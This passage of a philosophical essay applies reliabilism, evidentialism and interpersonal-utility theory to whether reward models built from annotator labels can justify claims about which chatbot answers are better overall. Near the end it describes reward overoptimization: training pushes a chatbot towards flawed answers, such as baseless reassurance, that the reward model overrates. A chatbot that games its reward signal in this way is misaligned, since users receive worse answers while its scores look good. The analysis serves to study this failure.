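2. A comparison that is neither true nor false adds nothing to this ratio.
3. Comparisons between different people's gains are neither true nor false.
4. So no procedure is reliable about such comparisons, and reliability cannot justify anyone in believing them.

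If a pipeline produced only comparisons that are neither true nor false, its reliability would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. An evidentialist who accepted the third premise would have a similar problem, since someone with good reason to think that a claim is neither true nor false can hardly have good evidence that it is true.

### Counting comparisons that have no truth value

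The first two premises are complicated by the different ways of measuring reliability. Suppose a pipeline makes 100 comparisons. Sixty of them are true or false, and the pipeline gets 57 of these right. No fact settles the other 40. The sceptic counts only the 60, so the pipeline scores 95 per cent, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn's measure counts all 100, so it scores 57 per cent.

If we use the higher figure of 95 per cent, Goldman's theory implies that the developer would be justified in believing the pipeline's answers to the 40 comparisons. A reliable process can justify a false belief, but it is much stranger to say that a good record on some questions justifies an answer to a question that has no right answer. A reliabilist can avoid this conclusion by treating the pipeline's handling of those 40 as a separate process, one that never produces a true answer.

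The sceptic's argument then applies to the 40 comparisons but not to the other 60. Its force depends on how many comparisons lack a truth value, and the third premise is that they all do.

### What strength of desire might consist in

Even if all the evidence fits rival comparisons, there may still be a fact that nobody can discover, so underdetermination alone does not establish the sceptic's third premise. Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, goes further than most sceptics in one respect and holds that people could not compare their utilities even if they had access to each other's mental states. But Piper denies that this rules out an objective fact about whether two people are equally satisfied.

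The sceptic therefore needs a further premise about minds, and could borrow one from Quine. According to List, Quine denied that there is a fact about which translation is right because he thought it bad method to posit facts that are inaccessible even in principle. But List also notes that on the radical form of Quine's view, even speakers lack access to their own meanings, whereas people are usually assumed to have access to their own utilities. If Ben can feel how much the gentle reply matters to him, his mind contains at least something that other people cannot observe. The sceptic can answer that Ben feels only how the gentle reply compares with other things he wants, and that nobody feels how it compares with what Ann wants.

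Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, describes two possibilities for the underlying facts. On the first, a desire has a strength of its own, which might consist in how many neurons connect or how strongly they connect. Ben's desire for the gentle reply would then be stronger than Ann's desire for the blunt one, weaker, or equally strong, whether or not anyone could measure either. The third premise would be false, and a procedure could get the comparison right.

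This possibility also allows what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a person whose satisfactions add far more to the total than anyone else's. If nothing observable distinguished the monster from other people, a procedure that treated people alike would get many comparisons involving that person wrong, and its developer would never find out.

On the second possibility, the only facts about desires are comparative. Ben prefers the gentle reply to the blunt one, perhaps twice as strongly as he prefers the blunt one to no reply, and there is no further fact about how much he wants it. A utility monster would then be impossible, because there would be no amount of desire for it to have more of. But nothing in Ann's mind or Ben's would make his gain twice hers either, which is what the sceptic needs. Coakley still thinks that comparisons between people are safer on this view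 than on the first. He can be right only if something other than the facts inside each mind makes such a comparison true.

If the comparative view rules out comparisons between people, it is hard to see how it could allow comparisons of one person at different times. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that people compare themselves with their past and future selves. Someone may say that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager, or choose a course of therapy because of the person she expects to become. Her psychology changes in between, so she is comparing how things go for two different minds. If strength of feeling consists only in comparisons made within one mind at one time, there is no fact about whether she enjoys the piano more now.

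A sceptic could accept that, or reply that memory connects Ann's past and present minds, while nothing similar connects her mind with Ben's. But Ann's memory of how much she enjoyed the piano can be accurate only if she enjoyed it to some degree, and if that degree can be compared with her present enjoyment. Memory would then give her access to a fact that doesn't depend on her remembering it. This is a decent reason to doubt that all the facts are comparative, though it doesn't show how finely anyone could compare Ann with Ben.

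### Nero and the burning of Rome

A comparison of two people's welfare could be true even if there were no exact ratio between their units. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) complained that economists had considered only two extremes, assuming either that everyone's welfare was fully comparable or that it was not comparable at all. He proposed a continuum of assumptions between them, because people often make judgements that require some comparability but not full comparability.

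In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says we may have no great difficulty accepting that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. We can accept this without being able to match everyone's utilities exactly.

To state the idea precisely, give each person i a positive weight wᵢ, which converts that person's units into a common one. Then x is better overall than y if

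Σ wᵢ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0

for every permitted set of weights. Pivato describes the permitted weights as forming a convex cone. This means that we get another permitted set if we multiply all the weights in one set by the same positive number, or if we mix two permitted sets.

If only one set of weights is permitted, apart from its multiples, gains are fully comparable and the formula ranks every pair of options. If every set of positive weights is permitted, x is better than y only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Sen's partial comparability covers the cases in between, which leave some pairs unranked, but fewer than when every set of positive weights is permitted.

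Suppose that on some provisional scale Nero gains 100 from the fire and 500,000 other Romans lose 1 each. The fire is worse overall unless Nero's weight is at least 5,000 times everybody else's. Jevons imagined one mind being a thousand times as susceptible as another. If Nero's were that much more susceptible than the other Romans', his gain would be 100,000 and their total loss would still be 500,000.

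The example does not refute a sceptic who permits every ratio, including 10,000. But that sceptic has to say that there is no fact about whether the fire was worse for the Romans as a whole, which is much harder to believe than that there is no fact about Ann and Ben.

Pivato gives two ways to understand the pairs that remain unranked. On the epistemological reading, there is a true and complete ranking, and we know only part of it. On the metaphysical reading, there is nothing more to know. He compares the two readings to two views of time in physics. In classical physics, there is a fact about the order of two distant events, even if we may be unable to tell which happened first. In special relativity, there is sometimes no such fact. If a cup falls on Earth and a flare erupts on the Sun, too close in time for light from either event to reach the other, the flare came neither before nor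 after the fall. If the flare had erupted an hour later, everyone would agree that it came second.

The third premise is false on either reading if some comparisons hold for every permitted set of weights. On the metaphysical reading, we can call a comparison true if it holds for every permitted set, false if it fails for every set, and neither if it holds for only some. A procedure can be reliable about the comparisons that are true or false.

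### Ann and Ben on a range of scales

Ann's measured difference was 1 in favour of x, and Ben's was 2 in favour of y. Let s be the number of Ann's units that one of Ben's is worth. Then the total difference in favour of y is 2s − 1 in Ann's units, so y is better for the two of them together whenever s is more than one half. The table shows what follows from three ranges for s.

| Permitted values of s | y's lead over x | Better overall |
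|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.6 to 1.5 | y |
| 0.25 to 4 | −0.5 to 7 | No verdict |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.8 to −0.2 | x |

A narrow range for s is enough for a verdict unless it includes one half. A wide range can also be enough if more people are on one side. If there are ten people like Ben for each one like Ann, and each of the ten has a value of s between 0.25 and 4, y leads by at least 4.

Sen thinks that limited comparability is often sufficient for a social decision. Pivato's examples include taking money from the very rich to help the very poor, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. Some choices between chatbot answers are as lopsided as these, such as when one answer mildly bores most readers and the other leads a few to poison themselves, but many others look more like Ann and Ben's.

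A reward model ranks y above x no matter how wide the range of s is. A developer who knew the range could instead report no comparison whenever the range included the tipping point. In the example of 100 comparisons, a pipeline that reported nothing for the 40 with no truth value would be right 95 per cent of the time on both ways of counting.

The range is hard to find because Ann's and Ben's choices do not reveal it. Its edges may also be blurred. If the lowest permitted value of s is 0.51, y is better, but if it is 0.49, there is no fact about which is better. Nobody could set the limit that precisely, so developers would often be unsure whether there was a fact about which option was better. This is a serious problem for close cases but does not affect Nero's.

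### Pivato's approximate comparisons

Pivato builds a model in which comparisons of how well off people are can be true without being exact. He describes each person by a psychological state (including personality, beliefs and memories) and a physical state (including health and wealth). An ordering then ranks combinations of the two. If Zara is healthy and safe while Juan is dying of haemorrhagic fever, her combination ranks above his. If their circumstances are about equally good, the ordering may leave their combinations unranked.

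The ordering must meet two requirements. First, for a person whose psychology stays the same, it must agree with that person's own ranking of physical states. Second, whatever state Zara is in, there must be some state in which Juan would be better off than she is, and another in which he would be worse off.

One of Pivato's examples puts limits on how far people's scales can differ. Everyone has the same zero, but the scales of two people can differ by a factor of up to c^d, where c is a constant greater than 1 and d is the psychological distance between them. For positive levels, a person at r₁ is definitely worse off than a person at r₂ only if

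c^d × r₁ < r₂

If c is 2 and the two people are one unit apart, someone at level 3 is definitely worse off than the other only if the other is above level 6. If they are two units apart, the other must be above level 12.

We can apply the same limits to gains. For Ann and Ben, s would lie between 1/c^d and c^d. If c were 2, y would be better on every permitted scale as long as Ann and Ben were less than one unit apart.

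Pivato offers this as an illustration and does not estimate c or d. Measuring the distance would be hard, because he counts a person's capacity for happiness as part of their psychology. Two people at distance zero therefore feel alike by definition. This is safer than Harsanyi's assumption that people who behave alike feel alike, but it means nobody can work out the distance from behaviour alone.

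Even comparisons that look obvious may contradict one another. One person seems better off than another if they do better on every measure of quality of life. Pivato reports a proof by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that this rule conflicts with respecting people's own rankings if their preferences differ even slightly. We can see the conflict by scoring four replies on two measures and assuming, for simplicity, that nothing else affects how well off Ann and Ben are.

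| Reply | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 2 |
| Improved gentle | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Blunt | 2 | 1 |
| Improved blunt | 2.01 | 1.01 |

Ann cares more about clarity, so she prefers the blunt reply even to the improved gentle one. Ben cares more about warmth, so he prefers the gentle reply even to the improved blunt one. Now compare them:

1. Ann with the improved gentle reply is better off than Ben with the gentle one, because hers is higher on both measures.
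2. Ann is better off still with the blunt reply, because she prefers it.
3. Ben with the improved blunt reply is better off than Ann with the blunt one, because his is higher on both measures.
4. Ben is better off still with the gentle reply, because he prefers it.

Ben with the gentle reply is therefore better off than Ben with the gentle reply, which is impossible. The second and fourth steps are only reports of what each person prefers, so the fault lies in the first or the third. A procedure that always followed the rule would sometimes be wrong, even about comparisons nearly everyone would find obvious. The rule fails because it lets a tiny advantage on every measure settle a comparison between people who value the measures differently. When the gap is as large as the one between Zara and Juan, the comparison does not depend on a tiny advantage.

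Pivato also considers building an ordering from the opinions of a jury. Each juror makes a complete set of comparisons, and the ordering keeps only those on which all the jurors agree. He notes that the rule must require unanimity, because accepting the view of 66 per cent of the jury could produce a circular ranking, as majorities did over disarmament and war. But a unanimous jury might share a prejudice, and it could never be mistaken if "Ben loses more" simply meant that every juror thinks so.

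### Procedures that define their own target

A developer could use the same device to make all of any reward model's rankings true, by defining "better overall" as "scored higher by our reward model". A rival could do the same for a model that reversed every ranking, and so could someone who ranked answers by tossing a coin. If each procedure's own results define what counts as correct, reliability no longer distinguishes perception from guesswork.

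Fixing the target by convention is more useful. List argues that indeterminacy does not make translation impossible, because once people adopt a translation scheme, there are definite answers within it about which sentences mean the same. A translator can then get those answers wrong. Similarly, a developer could choose a common scale for people's utilities before collecting any labels, and later discover that the pipeline misapplies it. The pipeline might apply that scale reliably, but the developer would still have to tell the public that "better overall" means better on the chosen scale, since another scale might have favoured a different answer.

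Coakley proposes a target that depends on evidence instead. He contrasts it with what he calls physical realism, the view that a person's welfare in some situation might really be 21 units, even though nobody, including that person, could ever learn the number. On his alternative, the overall good is a construct. There are facts about how each arrangement affects each person, and a sound theory of the good turns them into facts about which arrangements are better for that person and by how much. The true overall good is what we would be justified in believing if we knew all such facts and combined them correctly. He calls this a suggestive sketch and doesn't claim to have shown it is right.

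On Coakley's proposal, the comparison between Ann and Ben is true if all possible evidence, properly combined, would support it. If he is right, the third premise fails even if all the facts about desire are comparative. His proposal also differs from the developer's announcement, because it allows any actual procedure to be wrong. No actual procedure has all possible evidence, so further evidence can correct it.

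In an example from Coakley, a king can take all of a peasant's property, take three-quarters of it and spend a week digging turnips, or take half. The king, who is rich and hates digging, likes the first option best and the second least. The peasant likes the third best and the first least. Taking everything has a Borda score of two, and taking three-quarters and digging has a score of one, so by Borda score taking everything is better overall.

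Coakley calls this conclusion absurd and blames the choice of options. The three options are a poor sample of everything that could happen to the king and the peasant, and they make the king's dislike of digging look larger than the peasant's ruin. Suppose we add three more possibilities that the peasant ranks between losing three-quarters and losing everything, and that the king ranks below all the original options. Taking everything now scores five and taking three-quarters scores seven, so the extra evidence has reversed the result. A developer whose reward model ranks answers by Borda score could make the same mistake by comparing too narrow a selection of answers.

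People can also go wrong by ignoring what they already know. Coakley imagines someone who is told only that a slaveholder prefers to keep a slave and that the slave prefers to be free. These two preferences seem to balance until we consider the great deal we know about what slavery does to people. A developer who counts one label for the blunt reply against one for the gentle reply makes a similar mistake by ignoring available interviews in which patients describe how each reply affected them.

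Coakley says that complete evidence would leave no indeterminacy, but this holds only if just one way of combining that evidence is justified. If two ways of treating Ann and Ben evenly gave different answers, and neither was better justified, the sceptic could again say that there is no fact about which answer is right.

The other worry is specific to reliabilism. Coakley defines the true comparison as the one we would be justified in believing. A reliable process is one that tends to produce truths, so this definition would be circular if "justified" meant "produced by a reliable process". Coakley avoids the circularity by giving a broadly evidentialist defence of how he combines information about different people. A reliabilist can also adopt his definition, but only by letting evidence determine which comparisons are true.

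A procedure would then be reliable if it usually agreed with what all possible evidence would support. Developers cannot establish this just by checking that their rankings stop changing as they collect more labels. If a million more kings and peasants with the same preferences ranked the king's three options, the ranking would stay the same, and taking everything would still rank above taking three-quarters.

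## When reliability cannot be checked or does not cover the claim

Suppose there is a fact about whether Ann or Ben has more at stake, and a pipeline usually gets such facts right. Its developer may still be in no better position than Norman, an imaginary clairvoyant BonJour described in 1980. Norman's hunches about distant events are always correct, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

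Norman's belief about where the president is comes from a reliable process, so it is justified on the simplest version of reliabilism. BonJour thinks it plainly isn't. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) explains that BonJour considers two possibilities. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for this, or even for thinking that clairvoyance is possible. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he had no way to learn where the president is, and he should dismiss the idea as a hunch. BonJour calls the belief "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" in both cases.

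The philosopher Keith Lehrer's version of the case replaces the psychic power with a device that a surgeon secretly implants in a patient, Truetemp, during an operation. The device measures the air temperature and puts an accurate thought about it into his mind. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and doesn't check. Ordinary people can't judge the temperature so precisely, and he has no reason to think he is different.

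### A pipeline that is right by luck

A labelling pipeline can put a developer in the same position. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward function for each annotator, as Park and colleagues propose, and adds up the rewards. The method depends on everyone having the same k, which measures how closely a person's choices follow their utilities. Everyone in this developer's pool happens to have the same k, but nobody has established this, and nothing about how the company hires people made it likely. The developer's conclusion that y is better for Ann and Ben together is therefore correct, as are nearly all the pipeline's other comparisons.

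A second company's pool produces exactly the same labels, but Ben's counterpart there has four times the k of Ann's counterpart. The second developer reasons in the same way and wrongly concludes that y is better.

On Goldman's 1979 theory, the first developer is justified and the second isn't. On Feldman and Conee's view, both developers should suspend judgement, because they have the same labels, and those labels don't favour equal values of k over unequal ones.

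A reliabilist could object that the first developer does have evidence, since the labels from that pool almost always point to the right answer. An example from Juan Comesaña, which Beddor adapts, suggests why this isn't enough. A trainee doctor sees a patient whose symptoms could only come from one condition, but he hasn't studied the material and has no idea what causes them. The symptoms make the condition extremely likely, yet they don't seem to support the trainee's believing that the patient has it. Similarly, the developer has the labels but no reason to connect them with the size of people's gains.

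BonJour made a related complaint in 2003 about externalism, the view that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. He argued that an externalist gives people only conditional reasons. Here the reason would be that if the annotators share a scale, the developer has good grounds for thinking y better. This supports the conclusion about y only if the developer also has some reason to think the annotators share a scale. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* disputes BonJour's argument, and a reliabilist can say that the developer's belief is justified as long as the annotators do share a scale, even if the developer can't show it. But if a member of the public asked why the company thinks y is better, they would get only the conditional reason.

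### Goldman's replies about Norman

In 1986 Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against being clairvoyant. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now, because he would often have had beliefs he couldn't explain, and they would usually have turned out to be true. Since he has noticed nothing like this, he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant, which defeats his belief about the president. Beddor tests this reply by imagining a baby with the same power who has had no opportunity to check it. The baby believes, through clairvoyance, that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to call this belief justified, which suggests that Norman's belief is unjustified because he lacks the signs he would expect if he were clairvoyant.

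The reply works less well against the lucky developer. Norman could expect to see signs of clairvoyance, but annotators who share a k can produce exactly the same labels as annotators who don't, so the developer can't infer anything from the lack of signs. Other evidence may still count against the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues found that some art experts were more consistent with themselves than others, which gives anyone who has read the study some reason to doubt that k is the same for everybody. A developer who knows this and carries on anyway resembles Jones, who ignored his parents. A developer who has never come across such findings is more like the baby.

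Goldman's account of defeat covers evidence that people already have but fail to think about, and it doesn't require them to gather more. An awkward consequence is that a developer who never reads labelling studies could keep a justification that a better-informed colleague loses. Goldman can accept that the developer is justified and still criticise them for not reading the studies.

In 1986 Goldman also proposed assessing a process in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. People generally believe that clairvoyance doesn't work, so it is unreliable in normal worlds and Norman's belief is unjustified. People also generally believe that some of us choose more carefully than others. In most normal worlds, then, annotators in a pool would have different values of k, and a pipeline that assumed a single value would make many mistakes. This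 gives a plausible verdict on the lucky developer, but it makes justification depend on whatever people believe. Beddor reports the objections that those general beliefs might be unjustified or might contradict each other. The proposal is also little help with Truetemp, because people have no general beliefs about implanted thermometers.

From 1992, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman also proposed that people decide whether to call a belief justified by comparing how it was formed with mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable. Norman's power sounds like extrasensory perception, which is probably on the unreliable list, so people call his belief unjustified even after hearing that the power never fails. Someone might approve of the lucky pipeline because it resembles asking people what they want, or disapprove because it resembles guessing how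 much they want it. Berker (2015), in *Reply to Goldman*, points out that Goldman offered this only as a theory of how ordinary people make such judgements, and it can't establish that they are right.

### A track record is evidence

Norman could check whether his hunches are reliable. Suppose he writes down which of two cities he thinks the president is in, then reads the next day's newspaper, and does this 20 times. If he is right at least 19 times, he has very good evidence that he isn't guessing, since someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 50,000 sets of 20 tosses. That record supports his next hunch, so an evidentialist can accept it, as a reliabilist already did.

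The same is true of a pipeline, so the dispute between the two views matters much less once somebody has tested a procedure independently. Evidentialists and reliabilists could still disagree if a bad procedure passed by luck. An evidentialist would say that the developer is justified in trusting it, because the test result is evidence even if it is misleading. A reliabilist might agree, because the developer is now reasoning from past performance, and such reasoning is usually reliable.

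An independent test needs comparisons whose answers are known from some other source. Extreme cases provide a few. If one answer would poison Ben and the other would slightly bore Ann, the first is clearly worse. But a pipeline can pass this test with very inaccurate assumptions about k. If Ann picks the answer she finds less boring 52.5 per cent of the time, her log-odds are about 0.1. If Ben avoids the poison 99.3 per cent of the time, his are about 5. With k equal for both, his stake is 50 times hers. The pipeline therefore gets the right result unless his k is more than 50 times hers.

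In the original case of x and y, the result changes if Ben's k is more than twice Ann's. A hundred successes on extreme cases would show that k rarely differs by a factor of 50, but almost nothing about how often it differs by a factor of two. The developer could rely on this track record for other extreme cases, but not for the close comparisons that most pairs of chatbot answers involve.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

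A developer without an independent test might try to build a track record from the pipeline's own results. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel showed the problem with this in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is.

1. The gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full.
2. She puts the two together (the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full) and concludes that the gauge is accurate on this occasion.
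3. She repeats this on many other days and finds that the gauge is accurate every time.
4. She concludes that the gauge is generally reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Every step uses a reliable process (perception, the gauge, deduction or generalising from many cases), so reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne is justified in her conclusion. Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, because a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record.

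Stewart Cohen argued that this isn't only a problem for reliabilists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it arises for any theory on which a source can justify a belief before the believer is justified in thinking the source reliable. Many philosophers accept a similar view about knowledge, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Goldman among them. For example, an evidentialist may hold that a wall's looking red justifies believing it is red, even without prior evidence about one's eyesight. That evidentialist has to explain why people can't establish that their eyesight is reliable just by looking at many walls.

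Forbidding this for every source would be worse. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) starts from the idea that we can't trust perception unless we are already justified in believing it reliable. But we seem to need perception to find out whether it is reliable, so we could never start trusting it. Most philosophers who write about Roxanne therefore look for something wrong with her procedure in particular.

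One suggestion is that Roxanne carries out what the encyclopedia calls a "No Lose Investigation", which could never have counted against the hypothesis it was supposed to test. Jonathan Weisberg suggests that the gauge readings alone don't make it more probable that the gauge is accurate. On his account, Roxanne's conclusion looks better supported only after she turns the readings into beliefs about the tank and treats those beliefs as separate findings.

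A standard test of reward models can lead developers to make Roxanne's mistake, though none would openly reason as she does. The developer sets aside some of the annotators' labels, fits the scores to the rest, and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator chose. This fairly tests how well the model predicts the annotators' choices, and many models do badly. But it can't test comparisons between people, because Ann's and Ben's choices reveal only k and utility together. The developer should expect the same labels whether or not Ann and Ben have the same k, so no result could count against the assumption that they do.

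Weisberg's point applies too. Suppose a developer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the pool shares a k. After a million labels that fit equally well whether or not it does, the chance is still 10 per cent. It seems to rise only if the developer turns the labels into statements such as "Ben gains twice as much as Ann" and then counts these as confirmation.

When annotators disagree, testing reward models on the annotators' own labels can favour the worse model. In the earlier example of 60 small gains and 40 large losses, a model that ranks the majority's answer first agrees with 60 per cent of the labels set aside for testing, compared with 40 per cent for a model that ranks the minority's answer first. The second model is right about the total, but a developer who relies on this test will keep the first. Accuracy estimates based on agreement between annotators don't help, because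 they assume the majority is right.

New annotators would improve the test in one respect. If the first pool was unusual, perhaps because everyone in it worked for the same contractor, a second pool might choose differently and reveal the problem. But the second pool's choices would also depend on k and utility together, so agreement between the pools would not help the developer separate the two.

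### Which process produced the label

Goldman's theory leaves open which type of process we should use to judge the lucky pipeline. Reliability belongs to a type of process, and what the developer is doing fits two types. Adding up rewards from this particular pool nearly always gives the right comparison, but adding up rewards from any pool, on the assumption that k is equal, often gives the wrong one. Whether the developer is justified therefore seems to depend on which type we choose.

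Feldman and Conee have pressed this objection, known as the generality problem, since the 1980s. In one of their examples, which Beddor adapts, Smith looks out of the window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that produced this belief can be correctly described as perception, vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday, and each of these types of process has its own rate of error.

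Labels have the same problem, and the differences can be large. Suppose a developer's pool of annotators produces 1,000 comparisons between users. In 900 of them, all the users belong to a majority whose background the annotators share, and the pool gets 95 per cent right. The other 100 involve someone from a minority whom the annotators understand poorly, and the pool gets 40 per cent right. Overall, 855 + 40 = 895 comparisons are correct, or 89.5 per cent. Suppose also that half of the comparisons about medical replies involve the minority, so the pool gets 67.5 per cent of the medical comparisons right. Finally, suppose that human annotation in general is right 80 per cent of the time. For a single comparison that involves a minority user and a medical reply, the reliability could then be given as 40, 67.5, 80 or 89.5 per cent, depending on how the comparison is classified.

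| Process that produced the comparison | Share of its comparisons that are right |
|---|---|
| Human annotation | 80% |
| Annotation by this pool | 89.5% |
| Annotation of medical replies by this pool | 67.5% |
| Annotation by this pool where a minority user is involved | 40% |

If a process has to be right 85 per cent of the time to justify a belief, the developer is justified only on the second description. On the last description, the developer would be right more often by believing the opposite of the pool's judgement. The comparisons involving the minority make up a tenth of the total but contain 60 of the 105 errors.

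Reliabilists have proposed several ways to choose the right description, such as using the one ordinary people would give. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people nearly always call a picture of a Labrador a dog, rather than a Labrador or an animal, and people may be just as consistent in describing how beliefs are formed. Martin Jönsson showed participants clips from the television series *CSI* in which a character reached a conclusion, and asked how the character came to believe it. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb. Other participants' ratings of how reliable the process was also correlated strongly with ratings of how justified the belief was.

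This is decent evidence about how people talk, but it doesn't help the developer much. Most people would probably say "they asked people" if asked how the company knows that users are better off with blunt replies. That answer, the first row of the table, leaves out both the pool's skill with the majority and its failure with the minority.

Other reliabilists use psychology to describe the process. Jack Lyons includes the mental procedures that led to the belief and everything that systematically affects how they work, such as the light and how the person's attention was divided. This leaves out the day of the week, which doesn't affect what Smith sees. A similar rule for pipelines would include the users' background, because it affects how well the annotators do, and would therefore give the last row of the table.

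This is a better answer, but it is hard to know where to stop dividing. James Beebe's rule is to keep dividing a class of cases until further division makes no difference to accuracy. Suppose the pool is right about minority users when they want what the majority wants and wrong otherwise. Dividing the 100 comparisons again gives one class of 40 that are all right and another of 60 that are all wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of Beebe's rule fear it will reduce reliability to truth in this way. A comparison would then be justified whenever it was correct, and nobody could have a justified false belief.

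Goldman later responded that we often judge a process reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. He can conclude that she has a fairly reliable way of shooting, even if he can't say what it is. This seems right for shots like the ones Henry has watched, but he wouldn't know from them what to expect if she switched hands. Similarly, a developer who knows that a comparison involves a minority user is asking about a case unlike those used to judge reliability.

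An evidentialist can say which figure to use, because the answer depends on what the developer knows. A developer who knows only the overall result should give a comparison an 89.5 per cent chance of being right. If the developer then learns that the comparison involves a minority user, and how the pool does on such comparisons, the chance falls to 40 per cent. This is an advantage over reliabilism, although Comesaña argues that evidentialists face the generality problem elsewhere. They require a good belief to be based on the evidence as well as to fit it, so they have to say which of the many descriptions of the belief's causes shows what it was based on.

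### Prime numbers and minorities

Even if everyone agreed to assess the whole pool, Berker would object to the 89.5 per cent. He thinks process reliabilism lets success with many propositions make up for failure with a few, and compares this with killing one innocent person to save five others with her organs. In his example, someone forms the belief that a number is not prime whenever she considers a whole number with three to thirty digits. Only about 1.5 per cent of these numbers are prime, so if she considers them all equally often, she is right more than 98 per cent of the time. When she considers 101, which is prime, she believes it isn't. Berker says her success with other numbers does nothing to justify this belief.

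Goldman tried several ways of excluding the example. He pointed out that people mostly think about small numbers, many of which are prime, so Berker restricted the range. Goldman also distinguished processes wired into the mind from methods people learn, and said his theory was meant for the first. Berker asked us to imagine someone whose mind has the rule about primes wired in.

The distinction may matter more for pipelines than for primes. Developers learn to use reward models, and Goldman also requires that a learned method be acquired in an appropriate way. A developer who assumed equal values of k because that was the software's default might not meet this requirement. Goldman could then deny that the lucky developer is justified, but he would have to explain what counts as an appropriate way without simply requiring evidence that the method works.

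Goldman's main reply was that the relevant types of process must be "content-neutral", which is supposed to exclude rules such as believing whatever the Pope asserts. In 1979 he required a process to accept inputs with any content. Berker objects that sight and hearing would fail this test, since neither accepts every kind of content. By 2015 Goldman required only that a process handle many different contents. Berker then adds true beliefs on a wide range of subjects to his example until the process meets this requirement. The person in the example still believes that 101 isn't prime, and that belief still seems unjustified.

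Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn defend reliabilism against the charge that it trades some beliefs for others. Suppose a developer's groundless belief in a pipeline keeps a research project going, and the project later produces a hundred true findings. A reliabilist doesn't have to approve of the groundless belief, because only the beliefs that a process directly produces count towards its reliability. This is a good answer to such cases, and Berker accepts it. But it doesn't apply to the prime numbers example, where the same process directly produces both the true beliefs and the false ones.

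Berker has found a real problem with judging beliefs by an average, but evidentialists can face it too. Someone who knew that only 1.5 per cent of these numbers are prime, and knew nothing else about the number in front of her, would have strong evidence that it wasn't prime, yet she would be wrong about every prime she met. A developer who has only the overall figure of 89.5 per cent is in the same position with each minority user. The belief about 101 is so bad because anyone can check 101 with a little arithmetic. Similarly, a developer can often check how a pool does with different groups of users.

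Assessing the pipeline as a social practice makes the trade-off more explicit. Suppose a second pool gets 85 per cent of comparisons right for majority and minority alike. It produces 850 correct comparisons out of 1,000, against 895 from the first pool, so a developer who wants as many true beliefs as possible should use the first. But the first pool gets only 40 of the 100 comparisons involving the minority right, while the second gets 85. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think that people drawn to reliabilism because they value true belief should promote true belief overall, even where that means giving up reliabilism about justification. Anyone who takes this advice needs some further reason to object to the first pool.

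### Order, strength and the effects of training

So far, "95 per cent right" has meant right about the claim the developer wants to make. Published accuracy figures for reward models usually measure only how often the model puts two answers in the same order as an annotator did. Even if the order were always right, a developer couldn't tell from it how much better one answer is than the other.

Suppose answers A, B and C bring users total benefits of 10, 9 and 0, and a reward model gives them scores of 3, 1 and 0. The model ranks them correctly. The developer must choose between a bold setting, in which the chatbot gives A half the time and C the other half, and a cautious setting, in which it always gives B. The developer chooses the bold setting because its average score is 1.5, compared with 1 for the cautious one. But the average benefit is 5 for the bold setting and 9 for the cautious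 one.

Scores can easily misstate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If careful annotators all slightly prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, the fitted gap between the two versions will be large, although nobody gains much from the correction. The same can happen when annotators imagine being the user.

Training the chatbot creates a further difficulty, because a developer usually measures the reward model's accuracy on answers the chatbot gave before this training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw, such as baseless reassurance, that leads the reward model to score it above any ordinary answer. If the developer draws pairs of answers at random, about one pair in 500 includes a flawed answer. The model could rank all of those pairs wrongly and its measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

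Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and the flawed answers score highest. In the idealised formula given earlier, β measures how strongly the developer favours high scores. At β = 1, flawed answers rise from 0.1 per cent of the total to about 0.7 per cent. At β = 3 they make up about 29 per cent, and at β = 5 about 96 per cent. The reward model hasn't changed and would do as well as before on the old test, even though at β = 5 it misjudges most of what the chatbot writes.

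In Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, training a small Llama model on the HelpSteer2 labels by SimPO, without their correction, cut one of its win rates by more than half. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because SimPO works directly from the labels without one, and the fall could also have had causes other than the one in the example. But it does show that training towards what the labels favour can make a chatbot much worse by another standard.

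Part of this difficulty is what Matthew Frise calls the "temporality problem", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A process can be more reliable at one time than at another (weather forecasting, for example, has become more reliable over the years), so a reliabilist has to say which period counts. For a claim about the trained chatbot, the relevant measure is surely the reward model's accuracy on the answers that chatbot now gives. A developer can estimate this by collecting new labels for those answers. But if the annotators find baseless reassurance as appealing as the reward model's scores imply, their labels will agree with the scores, and the new test will not reveal the flaw either.

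## The evidentialist case for weighing people equally

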